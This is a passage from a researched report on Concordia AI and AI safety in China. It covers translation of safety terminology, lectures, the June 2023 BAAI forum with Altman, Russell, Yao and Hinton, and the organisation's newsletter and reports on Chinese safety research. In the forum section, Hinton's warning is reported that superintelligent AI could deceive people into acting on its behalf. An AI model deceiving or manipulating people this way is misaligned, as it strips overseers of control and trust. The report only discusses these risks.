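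Tse also co-edited a book, *Global Perspective on AI Governance*, for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. The Bush China Foundation's profile gives the Chinese title as 《全球视野下的人工智能治理》. SCAI's profile listed the book in December 2023, so it was out by then. Neither profile gives the publication year, the other editors or the chapters. The title suggests a collection of views from several countries, but it is unknown whether the book includes translated Western essays.

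The evidence about Concordia itself comes from an effective altruism forum. In August 2022 jskatt asked there, in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, whether anyone had translated introductory material on AI alignment into Mandarin. A research analyst at Concordia replied that the organisation had just finished a lecture series on alignment and, to market it, had "translated a bunch of AI alignment works from English into Chinese". Some of these works were probably by the lecturers, who included the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The analyst did not say where the translations appeared, though Concordia's WeChat account would have been the obvious place.

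| Work | Date | Who, and in what role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter | April 2018 or later, probably by 2019 | Tse, translator | OpenAI |
| Advice to AI authors on publishing in China | Undated | Tse, adviser | GovAI |
| Unnamed works on alignment | By August 2022 | Concordia, translator | jskatt's thread |
| *Global Perspective on AI Governance* | By December 2023 | Tse, co-editor | SCAI |

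Translation may have mattered less to Concordia as it grew. When Tse described the organisation's work to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, he listed standards and policy, collaboration with AI companies, and international dialogue, but not translation.

### Three books that it may or may not have helped with

A role for Concordia seems more plausible for *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, than for any other book. The Concordia analyst told jskatt that Huang Tiejun and the chair of BAAI had both endorsed the Chinese translation in 2021. Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. Tse had worked with BAAI, so he had contacts there. But the analyst cited the endorsements as a sign of Chinese interest in safety and did not say that Concordia had any part in them. The analyst listed Concordia's achievements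 a few paragraphs later, and would probably have mentioned a role in such a prominent book.

Public lists of translations would not show whether Concordia AI had advised on one. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced the Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions of his book but left out the Chinese one. It gave only the publisher and translator of each edition, so an organisation that had only advised would not appear.

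The evidence is weaker for the other two books. A participant in jskatt's thread mentioned a Chinese translation of *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, without saying who arranged it. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, spoke in Concordia's lecture series, so the organisation knew him, but this doesn't show that it worked on a Chinese edition. Russell, Ord and Christian could all be among the unnamed authors Tse advised, but so could many others.

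Others also translated safety texts into Chinese, so the existence of a Chinese version is not evidence that Concordia produced it. Volunteers translated Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management later produced its own full translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper whose authors include Tsinghua's Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

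### How a book gets into Chinese

In October 2020 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, asked *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?* One commenter replied that a Chinese publisher usually decides that a book will sell, buys the Chinese-language rights from the original publisher or the author, whichever holds them, and hires a translator. To speed this up, the commenter said, an outsider could ask the original publisher whether negotiations had begun and, if not, try to interest a Chinese publisher. The commenter suggested promising to buy 1,000 copies and give them away.

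Judging by its analyst's remarks, Concordia may have chosen texts on alignment to help fill a gap in Chinese safety research. Many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (making systems reliable under unusual conditions) and interpretability (understanding how systems reach their outputs), but fewer studied alignment, or how to give a system the right goal.

Someone also has to settle the terminology, which is difficult when a field is new. A professional translator and a specialist usually need to work together, because the translator may not know why writers in the field distinguish two similar words, and the specialist may write poor Chinese.

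A preface or an endorsement then introduces the book to local readers. In *中文版序* ("Preface to the Chinese edition"), written for an AI book from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's press, the author greets "dear Chinese readers" and updates the discussion to cover ChatGPT. Concordia had no known connection with that book. Endorsements like those from Huang and the BAAI chair show Chinese students and officials that senior scientists consider the subject respectable.

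An organisation like Concordia could help at any of these stages without being named in the book, for example by recommending a title, checking terms or asking a scientist for an endorsement. Translating an article for WeChat is much simpler, since it needs only a willing author and a translator, though the platform's censors can still block it.

### Safety or security?

In its charter, OpenAI promises research to "make AGI safe". Tse translated this as 确保通用人工智能安全, "ensure that AGI is 安全". The word 安全 is awkward for the field because it can mean either "safe" or "secure".

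安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure", so the same Chinese sentence can describe two kinds of work. One is protecting people from an AI system, which involves studying whether it might pursue goals its developers never intended and whether anyone could stop it. The other is protecting the system from hackers, thieves and corrupted training data. A company could do one well and neglect the other.

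Tse's heading for the passage is 关注长远安全问题, roughly "attention to long-term safety problems". In the next point under that heading, OpenAI warns that a race to AGI could leave too little time for precautions. The heading contains both characters of Concordia's Chinese name, 安远, which supports reading the name as "long-term safety".

Further down, OpenAI mentions "safety and security concerns", so Tse needed two words and wrote 安全和安保. 安保 usually refers to guards and protective measures, so putting it beside 安全 makes clear that 安全 means safety. On its own, 安全 is still ambiguous, because Chinese computer specialists also use it for security, as in 网络安全, the ordinary word for cybersecurity.

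Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020) used 安全 to mean security in *人工智能安全框架（2020年）*, a framework for CAICT, so "AI Security Framework" is the better translation of its title. They wrote that AI infrastructure, development and applications "face" growing 安全 risks, which makes AI the thing under threat. The industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided their work, and their partners included 360, a company that sells security software.

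New America faced a harder choice between "safety" and "security" in 2019, when it translated excerpts from an earlier CAICT white paper. It used "security" in the English title and throughout the opening discussion, which begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942 and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned about machines harming people. "Safety" would suit those lines better, even if "security" suits other parts of the paper.

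A third common meaning is "content security" (内容安全), which Chinese regulators put first. In *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, a strategy paper on AI and content, Zhu and Wang (2021) define it as both protecting information and ensuring that it meets political, legal and moral requirements. A Chinese regulator who wants a chatbot to be 安全 may therefore be thinking about its answers on politics. A foreign reader who sees only the translation "AI safety" could easily think the regulator is worried about losing control of AI.

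### Alignment and existential risk

The standard Chinese word for alignment is now 对齐, but Tse did not use it in the charter. He translated "value-aligned" as 与人类价值观相符, "consistent with human values". This phrase is easy to understand but too long to name a research field. It also specifies human values, while the English leaves open whose values the project should share. Tse translated OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" loosely too, as 首要任务, "most important task", which loses the legal sense of what a trustee owes a beneficiary.

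Researchers adopted 对齐 as the Chinese term for "alignment", although it is the everyday word for lining up things such as text on a page and a newcomer could not guess its technical meaning. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a survey from Tianjin University, uses it alongside Chinese terms for two ideas associated with Nick Bostrom. 正交性 (orthogonality) is the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and 工具性趋同 (instrumental convergence) is the idea that systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The survey also restates the argument in short Chinese words, as a need to combine 智 (intelligence) with 善 (goodness), which is closer to rewriting the idea for Chinese readers than to translating it.

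Philosophers have also taken up the term, and some object to it. In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, Sun and Wang call 价值对齐 (value alignment) the dominant approach to governing AI ethics and criticise it as too centred on humans. They worry that AI systems could instead gradually change people's values. Nothing connects Concordia with the choice of 对齐, although its lectures and translations may have helped to spread the term.

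"Existential risk" has proved harder to translate into Chinese. The Center for AI Safety's *About AI Risk* treats it as more extreme than a catastrophic risk, which threatens human wellbeing on a global scale. The term covers both extinction and a future in which people survive with no prospect of recovering what they have lost.

None of the common Chinese renderings covers all of this neatly:

- 生存危机 means "survival crisis", and looks like the name of the computer game that the 80,000 Hours guide warned about.
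- 灭绝风险 means "extinction risk". Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, use it correctly when they translate the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which was about extinction. As a translation of "existential risk" it would leave out the futures in which people survive.
- 存在风险 is a literal translation, "existence risk". A newspaper supplement, 读品周刊's *我们重新来到奥本海默时刻* (2024), uses it for Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But 存在 is also the ordinary verb "to exist", so "AI存在风险" looks like a mild remark that AI has risks.

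### Todd's argument for waiting

Problems like these were part of Benjamin Todd's case against translating effective altruism too soon. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) dates from the same year as his China guide with Tse and shares much of its reasoning, but it is more specific about what can go wrong and what to do instead.

Todd's main worry was "lock-in", meaning that early impressions are hard to change. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate) years after it had stopped recommending this as the usual best choice. He feared that translators would create the same problem in other languages, because the available books were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, concentrates on charity and global health, while the movement's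 leaders had come to care more about careers, policy and catastrophic risks.

Todd also thought that a few committed people were worth far more than a large audience. Someone who gives 20% of their income instead of 2% makes ten times the effort. If they also choose causes that are ten times as effective, they do 100 times as much good. These numbers are only illustrative, since Todd did not measure either factor.

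The recommended alternative was to start with conversations. Organisers would build a group of about 100 people and test written material on them extensively before publishing any. Even then, they should prefer books and podcasts to short articles. Todd thought French was fairly safe, while Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic needed the longest wait.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that most of the argument was against mass publicity, not translation. This reader added that small groups needed something to read in their own language, and that without it their leaders might improvise and drift further from the original ideas. Todd replied that people who translated a book usually went on to promote it widely. A Czech organiser objected that waiting also has drawbacks, because capable volunteers lose interest and find other things to do.

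The experience of German-speaking countries supported Todd's view. A member of the movement there reported that the introductory books had come out in German, but most of the advanced material had not. Journalists kept asking about donations, and many of their articles quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide.

A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but doubted that personal contact was safe. The reader's missionary friends had said about ten years earlier that police watched their meetings closely and kept them to fewer than 20 people. A foreign movement that recruited quietly could look more suspicious to the authorities than one that published a book.

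Todd later softened the advice, saying that expansion into new languages was very important and that the original article may have been too negative about culturally close countries. He recommended building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it. Open Philanthropy came to a similar view of staffing. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, Rose and Waldmann (2022) announced a programme that made about 40 grants, mostly to part-time translators. In November 2023 they ended the part-time grants and sought full-time translators instead.

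It is unclear how far these warnings apply to AI safety. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought they applied "just as strongly", but jskatt suspected that alignment texts were less risky, since a reader can see why a powerful AI system might be dangerous without accepting a theory about how to do the most good. That is probably right for technical papers. Chinese researchers took up 对齐 (alignment) and argued about it in their own journals, which they probably would not have done if it had struck them as a foreign ideology. Popular books about human extinction carry more of the risk that Todd described.

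Concordia partly met Todd's later standard. It had bilingual staff in Beijing and used translations to bring people to lectures where they could hear from the researchers. But the analyst described translations of English works, not new writing for Chinese readers, and did not say whether anyone had first tested the translations on a small group.

### Who read them?

No readership or sales figures are available for any of this work, including the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, the Tongji book and the translated articles. The Concordia analyst did not say whether the articles drew people to the lectures.

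The scientists Concordia most wanted to reach may not have needed translations. In their 2021 paper on AGI, Huang and his co-authors based their summary of alignment approaches on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known technical paper. Chinese versions would have been more useful to students, officials and general readers. By 2024, students could also use a beginner's survey in Chinese and online tutorials by Ji and colleagues at Peking University instead.

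*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* criticized Chinese safety discussion online, describing forums full of expatriates and people outside China who posted mostly in English and repeated or translated Western concepts. The writer begged people not to carry out a proposal to translate into Chinese the Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. The writer considered Concordia the only significant safety group in the country.

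## How did it train, convene and advise people in China?

Before the Bletchley summit, Concordia ran a lecture series on alignment and co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at one of China's leading AI conferences. It says it also organised a fellowship and did consulting work. The forum is by far the best documented of these activities, because its speakers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the press covered it. Most of what is known about the others comes from Concordia's staff.

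### Lectures and a fellowship

Concordia translated its alignment articles in 2022 to advertise the lecture series. The analyst who described them in jskatt's thread posted as "kwanyee", so this was almost certainly Kwan Yee Ng. Ng called it the "first ever lecture series on AI alignment in China" and said it had finished recently, which puts the end of the series in the summer of 2022 or a little earlier. The speakers included:

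- Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback;
- Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*;
- David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge;
- Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*;
- Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley;
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

All six were based in the West, and senior Chinese scientists had begun to cite their work. The 2021 paper on AGI by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues cited Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano and Steinhardt had co-written. Huang and Gao belonged to a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. Their paper recommended that China study the international discussion of AGI policy more closely, and Concordia's lectures gave Chinese audiences a way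 to do so.

The claim to be first is plausible, since Huang and his co-authors had remarked on how little attention AGI safety received in China. But a university could easily have held a few talks on the subject without anyone abroad hearing of them. The number of lectures, the size of the audience and the names of any host institutions are unknown.

A lecture series also gives a keen student little to do next. jskatt had asked for a Mandarin equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a structured introductory course in English. jskatt argued that the usual route into the field required too many steps. A reader had to care about doing good, accept effective altruism, decide that alignment mattered, and only then look for somewhere to start. Mandarin speakers who got that far would find few, if any, structured ways to learn the subject. A course on alignment could skip the earlier steps.

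Concordia later offered something closer to this. In their May 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse list "the first AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship program in China" among its achievements, but give no date. The same list includes the June 2023 forum and Concordia's attendance at Bletchley that November, so the fellowship could have started before or after the summit.

No syllabus, selection rules or names of fellows are publicly known for the fellowship. It is also unclear from the name what kind of programme it was. Safety organisations use "fellowship" both for a few weeks of evening reading, which mainly introduces people to the subject, and for months of paid research under a mentor, which can produce papers.

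There is no good evidence that Concordia ran reading groups or a careers service in these years. Tse had given career advice in the 80,000 Hours guide, but mostly to Western readers.

Anyone who finished a course in 2022 or 2023 then faced the shortage of jobs and money, and Concordia had no known means of paying them to work on alignment. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, did safety research on how to make the internal decisions of AI models understandable to people. In *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), published by the Shanghai-based English-language outlet Sixth Tone, he estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. "What I'm doing now doesn't necessarily guarantee a reward career-wise," he said.

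### Academic workshops

Tse's work on academic workshops was separate from Concordia's own events. Besides the safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, SCAI credits him with serving on the programme committee of a workshop at the International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods (ICFEM). Programme committee members read submitted papers and help decide which to accept, but they do not necessarily organise the event or choose its theme.

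ICFEM is more specialised than the other two conferences. Its participants work on formal methods, in which engineers describe mathematically what a system must do and then try to prove that it does it. This is difficult for modern AI. Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award for work on automated verification, discussed the problem at BAAI's 2023 conference. He defined a system as explainable if a mathematical model, or another model people can understand, can describe its behaviour. Many AI systems don't meet that definition, so their properties are hard to verify.

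SCAI gives no years for the three committees, but the claim could be checked against their membership lists. Through the work, Tse would have met technical researchers, including some in China. Wendell Wallach said on the Carnegie Council podcast that Tse attends AI ethics and safety forums in China and all over the world. However, a reviewer has little influence on a workshop, and these international gatherings would have gone ahead without him.

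### The June 2023 forum at BAAI

BAAI's annual conference is among the most important events in Chinese AI. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, it is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the country's most-watched television show, and more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in 2023, some of them online. That year's conference opened in Beijing's Zhongguancun district on 9 June with speeches by a deputy mayor and by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who spoke at Bletchley five months later.

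The forum on AI safety and alignment ran all day on Saturday 10 June. Zhou, Ng and Tse write that Concordia "co-hosted" it. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview published the day before on a financial news site, partly supports this. It lists "Xie Minxi, founder of Anyuan AI" among the people due to attend. Xie Minxi is the Mandarin form of Tse's name, and Anyuan (安远) is Concordia's Chinese name. But Longport names BAAI as the host of the conference and does not say who organised the forum.

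Concordia probably co-hosted the event. Inventing the role would have been reckless, since BAAI could have contradicted it and Concordia depended on good relations with such institutions. It is less clear how the two divided the work, including who chose the subjects, invited the speakers and paid the costs.

Several people from the 2022 lecture series also took part in events in Beijing that week, which suggests that Concordia's contacts were useful. Christian was on the forum's programme and Tegmark spoke at the conference. Two days before the forum, Tegmark and Krueger had discussed the risks of AI at a Tsinghua event hosted by Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua AIR, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks*, 2023). Zhang, a former president of Baidu, runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). But BAAI had its own connections. Stuart Russell had discussed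 AGI safety with its chair, Zhang Hongjiang, at a Chinese conference in 2021, and Altman was already on a tour of more than 20 countries.

The people named in the coverage were about evenly split between China and the West:

| Speaker | Position at the time | Part in the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Opening talk by video, then questions |
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley | Dialogue with Yao |
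| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and Turing Award winner | Dialogue with Russell |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning pioneer who had just left Google | Closing talk |
| Zhang Bo | Professor at Tsinghua | Announced |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Chair of BAAI | Announced |
| Brian Tse | Founder of Concordia | Announced |
| Christopher Olah | Co-founder of Anthropic, an American AI company | Announced |
| Brian Christian | Author | Announced |

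"Announced" means Longport named the person in advance; the other four spoke, according to press reports. The list is incomplete, since a full day would have had more speakers. Longport also promised sessions on the safety of Chinese language models and on how to make large models pursue the "correct" goals.

The programme also included the release of a book that appears in Longport's machine translation as "Man-Machine Alignment". This was almost certainly 人机对齐, the Chinese edition of Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Concordia therefore helped to host the book's release, though that does not make it responsible for the translation.

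### What the speakers argued

Altman mainly appealed for cooperation in his talk, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). He said the problems of existing AI deserved serious effort, but he was confident people would solve them and was more concerned about future systems. He argued that countries should agree on international standards through a process open to all of them, and find ways to verify that others were developing powerful AI safely. He suggested starting with scientists, who could share safety findings while respecting intellectual property.

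He also described some of OpenAI's research, including scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. People may need this help to check the work of a model that knows more than they do. Asked about China, Altman said he looked forward to joint efforts by Chinese and American researchers. His company's products had set off the current race, and he did not announce any joint project.

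Russell was more critical of companies like OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) summarises his dialogue with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi). Russell said that engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but the builders of a language model do not know what properties it has or what inside it produces them. He denied that ChatGPT and GPT-4 understand the world, and thought language models were only one of the parts needed for AGI.

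He worried most about competition. Technology companies had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks, and people could lose control of their future as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans. Tse had expressed a similar fear of a race in 2019.

Yao began by saying that humans needed to solve their own problems before they considered how to control AI. He asked how anyone could stop a person from building powerful machines to serve personal goals at others' expense. He also said that nobody should assume a machine is fair. It might try to change how people behave or, as he then put it more precisely, its owners might want to do so and hide that intention inside a complicated program.

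Russell feared a system that nobody controls, while Yao gave the example of a system that does exactly what a bad owner wants. Technical alignment research might help with Russell's problem but would do little about Yao's, because that system is already aligned with its owner. Yao still reached a conclusion close to Altman's. He wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI in the short period before anyone built AGI and an arms race began.

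Hinton closed the day. Much of his talk was a technical discussion of "mortal computation", his name for training a model to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware. This could save a great deal of energy, but the model's knowledge could not simply be copied to another machine. He then turned to superintelligence, which he now expected much sooner than before. He said such systems would become very good at deceiving people and could use deception to get people to act on their behalf, and he could not see how to prevent this.

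He said one small reason for hope was that people build AI systems, so the systems might lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave humans and their relatives. But he knew of no case where less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones, and he asked the young researchers in the audience to work on the problem.

Chinese researchers at the wider conference heard the Western disagreement about AI risk as well as the warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that machines were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence because they could not yet reason, plan or understand the physical world as people do. He expected future systems to be controllable because their designers would set their goals, and he did not think they would want to dominate anyone.

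BAAI also released new models at the conference, including language models with up to 33 billion parameters that anyone could download. Huang Tiejun presented them less than three months after signing the letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. The new models were far weaker than GPT-4, so releasing them did not directly contradict the letter. The forum took up one day of a conference devoted mostly to making AI more capable. BAAI's new evaluation system, FlagEval, had 84,433 test questions and assessed models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, but did not test whether they could help someone build a weapon.

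### Was it the first of its kind?

Sixth Tone says the 2023 conference was the first in BAAI's series to devote a full day to the risks of AGI. Concordia had made a similar claim in October 2023, writing in the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* that the subject had not previously been common enough to get "dedicated discussion" at BAAI's conference or at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Sixth Tone may not be an independent source on this point, because it relied on Concordia's report for much of its article and also interviewed Ng.

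The claim about a full day is probably right. The broader claim about dedicated discussion is harder to reconcile with Ng's 2022 reference to a conversation about AGI safety that Zhang Hongjiang had with Russell in 2021 "at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences". Either that was a different conference, or Concordia did not count one conversation as dedicated discussion. Concordia's summary also mentions in-depth discussions of the subject outside BAAI in 2023, at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology event in Beijing.

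### Advising companies and officials

Concordia's consulting, like most consulting, has left fewer public traces than a conference would. Zhou, Ng and Tse write that Concordia advises on AI safety in China by "hosting forums, organizing lectures, and advising on policy". The forums and lectures have already been described. Zhou, Ng and Tse do not identify the policy, the officials who received the advice or the form it took.

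None of the companies that paid Concordia consulting fees before the summit is publicly named. A consultant in this field might train staff, test a model for dangerous behaviour or write a safety policy, but it is unknown which of these services, if any, Concordia's clients bought. The Bush China Foundation says Tse has advised think tanks but does not name them. His advice to OpenAI came too early, or almost too early, to count as Concordia's work.

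The most concrete written advice is a report called "Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models", which Zhou, Ng and Tse say Concordia co-authored. They don't name the other authors or give a date, so it may have appeared after the summit. The topic was relevant in Beijing, where BAAI published a model's files in June 2023. A developer cannot recall published files if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model. It is not known whether a client asked for the report or whether any developer followed it.

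We can learn little about this period from Tse's position at the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, because he could have held it for at most two months before the summit. The alliance announced its safety governance committee only in September 2023. The committee's early work included publishing a safety benchmark that dealt mostly with content and data security, and two tests of AI "consciousness", one of them for "anti-humanity tendencies". It was also exploring a project on alignment, and Sixth Tone reports that the alliance announced a "deep alignment" project in October 2023. Tse's part in this work is undocumented.

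By 2025 Concordia had a larger advisory role. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that its work on standards and with companies included taking part in national committees, consulting for government bodies and writing a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. He was describing current work, which is not evidence that Concordia did the same before the summit. Its May 2024 list of achievements did not mention a seat on any national standards committee.

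If Concordia did advise Chinese developers on frontier risks before the summit, the advice had little visible effect. In an October 2023 report, Concordia found that Chinese labs had "largely adopted a passive approach" to governing those risks themselves. The labs that published safety tests had mostly checked whether their models were truthful and avoided toxic language, and had not tested for more dangerous abilities.

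### What changed as a result?

The forum is the place to look for results, because it brought influential people together on a known date. Around that time, Zhang Hongjiang told the American technology journalist Will Knight (2023) that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks but would "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment". This was a notable commitment from the head of a state-backed institute, but he linked it to new developments in AI, not to anything he had heard at the forum. He also called the problem tricky, because "smarter models can actually make things safer".

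In October 2023 Yao and Russell worked together again, convening the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England with Zhang Ya-Qin and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). The June events may have helped, since Yao and Russell had shared a stage and Zhang had hosted Tegmark and Krueger in the same week. But Concordia was not one of the four conveners, and scientists of this rank can arrange a meeting without an intermediary.

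Zhang Ya-Qin is also an example of how hard it is to assign credit. In November 2023 he called for developers to spend 10% of their capital on AI safety. Kai-Fu Lee, a well-known investor who had previously talked more about deepfakes and bias, proposed assigning at least a fifth of researchers to the work. Neither man has publicly credited Concordia, and both had by then heard months of public argument about AI risk from many sources.

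Concordia's effect on research is also hard to determine. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* reported three new surveys of alignment and evaluation by Chinese groups in autumn 2023, and the organisation later counted a large rise in Chinese safety papers. These came after the lectures and the forum, but also after the release of ChatGPT, the two open letters and decisions by several Chinese cities to support large models. Some of those cities called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. No paper or research group is known to have come out of a Concordia course.

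Singer and colleagues explain the growth of Chinese interest in AI safety without giving Concordia a leading part. In their account, it began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and the subject gained legitimacy when senior Chinese figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement and attended the Bletchley summit. This fits the dates better than an account that starts with Concordia, since Huang, Zeng and others had spoken up before it existed. Concordia could still have contributed by helping such people meet foreign researchers and find an audience at home.

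Fu Jie told Sixth Tone that awareness of safety among Chinese AI researchers had risen "noticeably" during 2023 and that he had more chances to work with foreign scholars. The BAAI forum probably contributed to that, given its speakers and its place in a major conference, but it's impossible to know how much without evidence from people who attended.

Concordia AI followed its successful June forum by chairing a session on frontier safety on 9 December 2023, at a governance conference organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The guests included Zhang Bo, who had also been on the forum's programme.

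## What did it tell foreign readers about AI safety in China?

Concordia told foreign readers that Chinese interest in AI safety was real and growing quickly, but that Chinese companies and regulators had so far done little about the most serious risks. It made this argument in English in the second half of 2023, through a newsletter, a website of translated articles and a report of about 160 pages, *State of AI Safety in China*. Later evidence mostly supports the argument. The report was weakest on the views of Chinese experts in general and the Chinese public.

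### The newsletter and the translations

Concordia launched its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in or soon after mid-August 2023, judging by the latest event in the first issue. In that issue, Concordia promised to focus on extreme risks from frontier models and to publish about every two weeks. By May 2024, the newsletter had over 700 subscribers from AI labs, governments, think tanks and the media, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. Concordia still publishes it, though less often than planned. The regular briefs in its archive reach number 31 in October 2026, and publishing every two weeks would have produced about 80 by then.

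In most items in the early issues, Concordia gives the background, summarises a speech, law or paper, and then adds its own interpretation under the heading "Implications". In July 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Concordia thought this suggested that the government knew and cared about extreme AI risks. It also reported that Zhang had accused a "certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", and it questioned how quickly the Chinese or any other government would act.

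In another item in the first issue, Concordia read more into a speech than the words support. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had called for countries to avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia knew of no earlier public reference to the problem by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company, and it suggested that Baidu might be open to safety talks with foreign developers. But Li had also said that a country must first get to the card table to have a say in the rules, which is an argument for building powerful AI.

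The translation website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, opened at about the same time. Concordia used it to publish English translations of writing on AI risk by Zeng Yi and other leading Chinese thinkers. Because Concordia chose the texts for their subject, readers can learn from the collection what these people believe, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

Concordia also organised the English translation of a draft AI law for DigiChina, a Stanford University project, which published it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited the text, and DigiChina warned that it had not checked their work for accuracy. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had written the draft on their own initiative. They wanted developers of the riskiest AI products to need a government permit, with conditions that included employing staff who understood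 human supervision of AI. In the newsletter, Concordia told readers that the draft was mainly about promoting innovation and that experts did not generally consider the academy a key influence on AI policy.

### How Concordia counted safety research

The report came out on 23 October 2023, nine days before the Bletchley summit. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces its executive summary, in which Concordia said that at least thirteen notable Chinese labs had produced a surge of safety preprints (papers released before peer review) over the past year. To get models to do what people want, the labs mostly used versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Concordia said Chinese researchers had also done internationally notable work on robustness, and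 that their work on interpretability dealt largely with systems that process images.

The second edition, from May 2024, gives figures for the surge and uses a stricter method. Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers and preprints from April 2023 onwards to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. They included only research on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for science, and acknowledged that this left out many safety papers on smaller models. They looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who probably guided the research, and counted a group as "key" if one of its researchers was among those last authors on at least three papers.

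Zhou, Ng and Tse used this stricter rule to revise the list seven months after foreign readers saw it in October 2023. They removed five of the thirteen groups for having published too little relevant work, combined two Tsinghua groups under the same professor, and added four new ones, which left eleven. Some of the removed groups may still have been doing safety research on smaller models.

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups | Source |
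|---|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule | Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| About November 2023 to May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 | Zhou, Ng and Tse |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 | EconoTimes |

The last two rows come from press coverage of Concordia's July 2026 edition. EconoTimes adds that 20 of the 28 groups were at universities and that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten.

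The count supports the first edition's claim that research was growing, though the "surge" of 2023 amounted to about six papers a month. Growth since then is harder to measure because the recent figures are for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate, while the earlier ones are averages. It is also unclear whether Concordia applied the same rule in 2026 as in 2024. Chinese research on large models has very probably increased overall, so safety's share of it could be constant or even shrinking.

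The number of papers is also a poor measure of their quality. Zhou, Ng and Tse tried to estimate quality from the researchers' careers, and found that eight of the eleven groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who was among the most cited 2% in their field. They called these measures "incomplete and lagging" and advised readers to judge the papers for themselves. A scientist could have earned either distinction for work unrelated to safety.

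### Chinese law and diplomacy

Concordia concluded that China's domestic laws gave it powerful tools that it was not yet using against frontier risks but could use later. These included the algorithm registry, through which companies file information about their algorithms with the government, and the safety and security review that some AI services must undergo. Concordia's evidence was mostly regulations, standards and expert proposals, so it could not establish whether officials would use these tools that way. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, also told Sixth Tone that regulators could use the registry for AGI one day.

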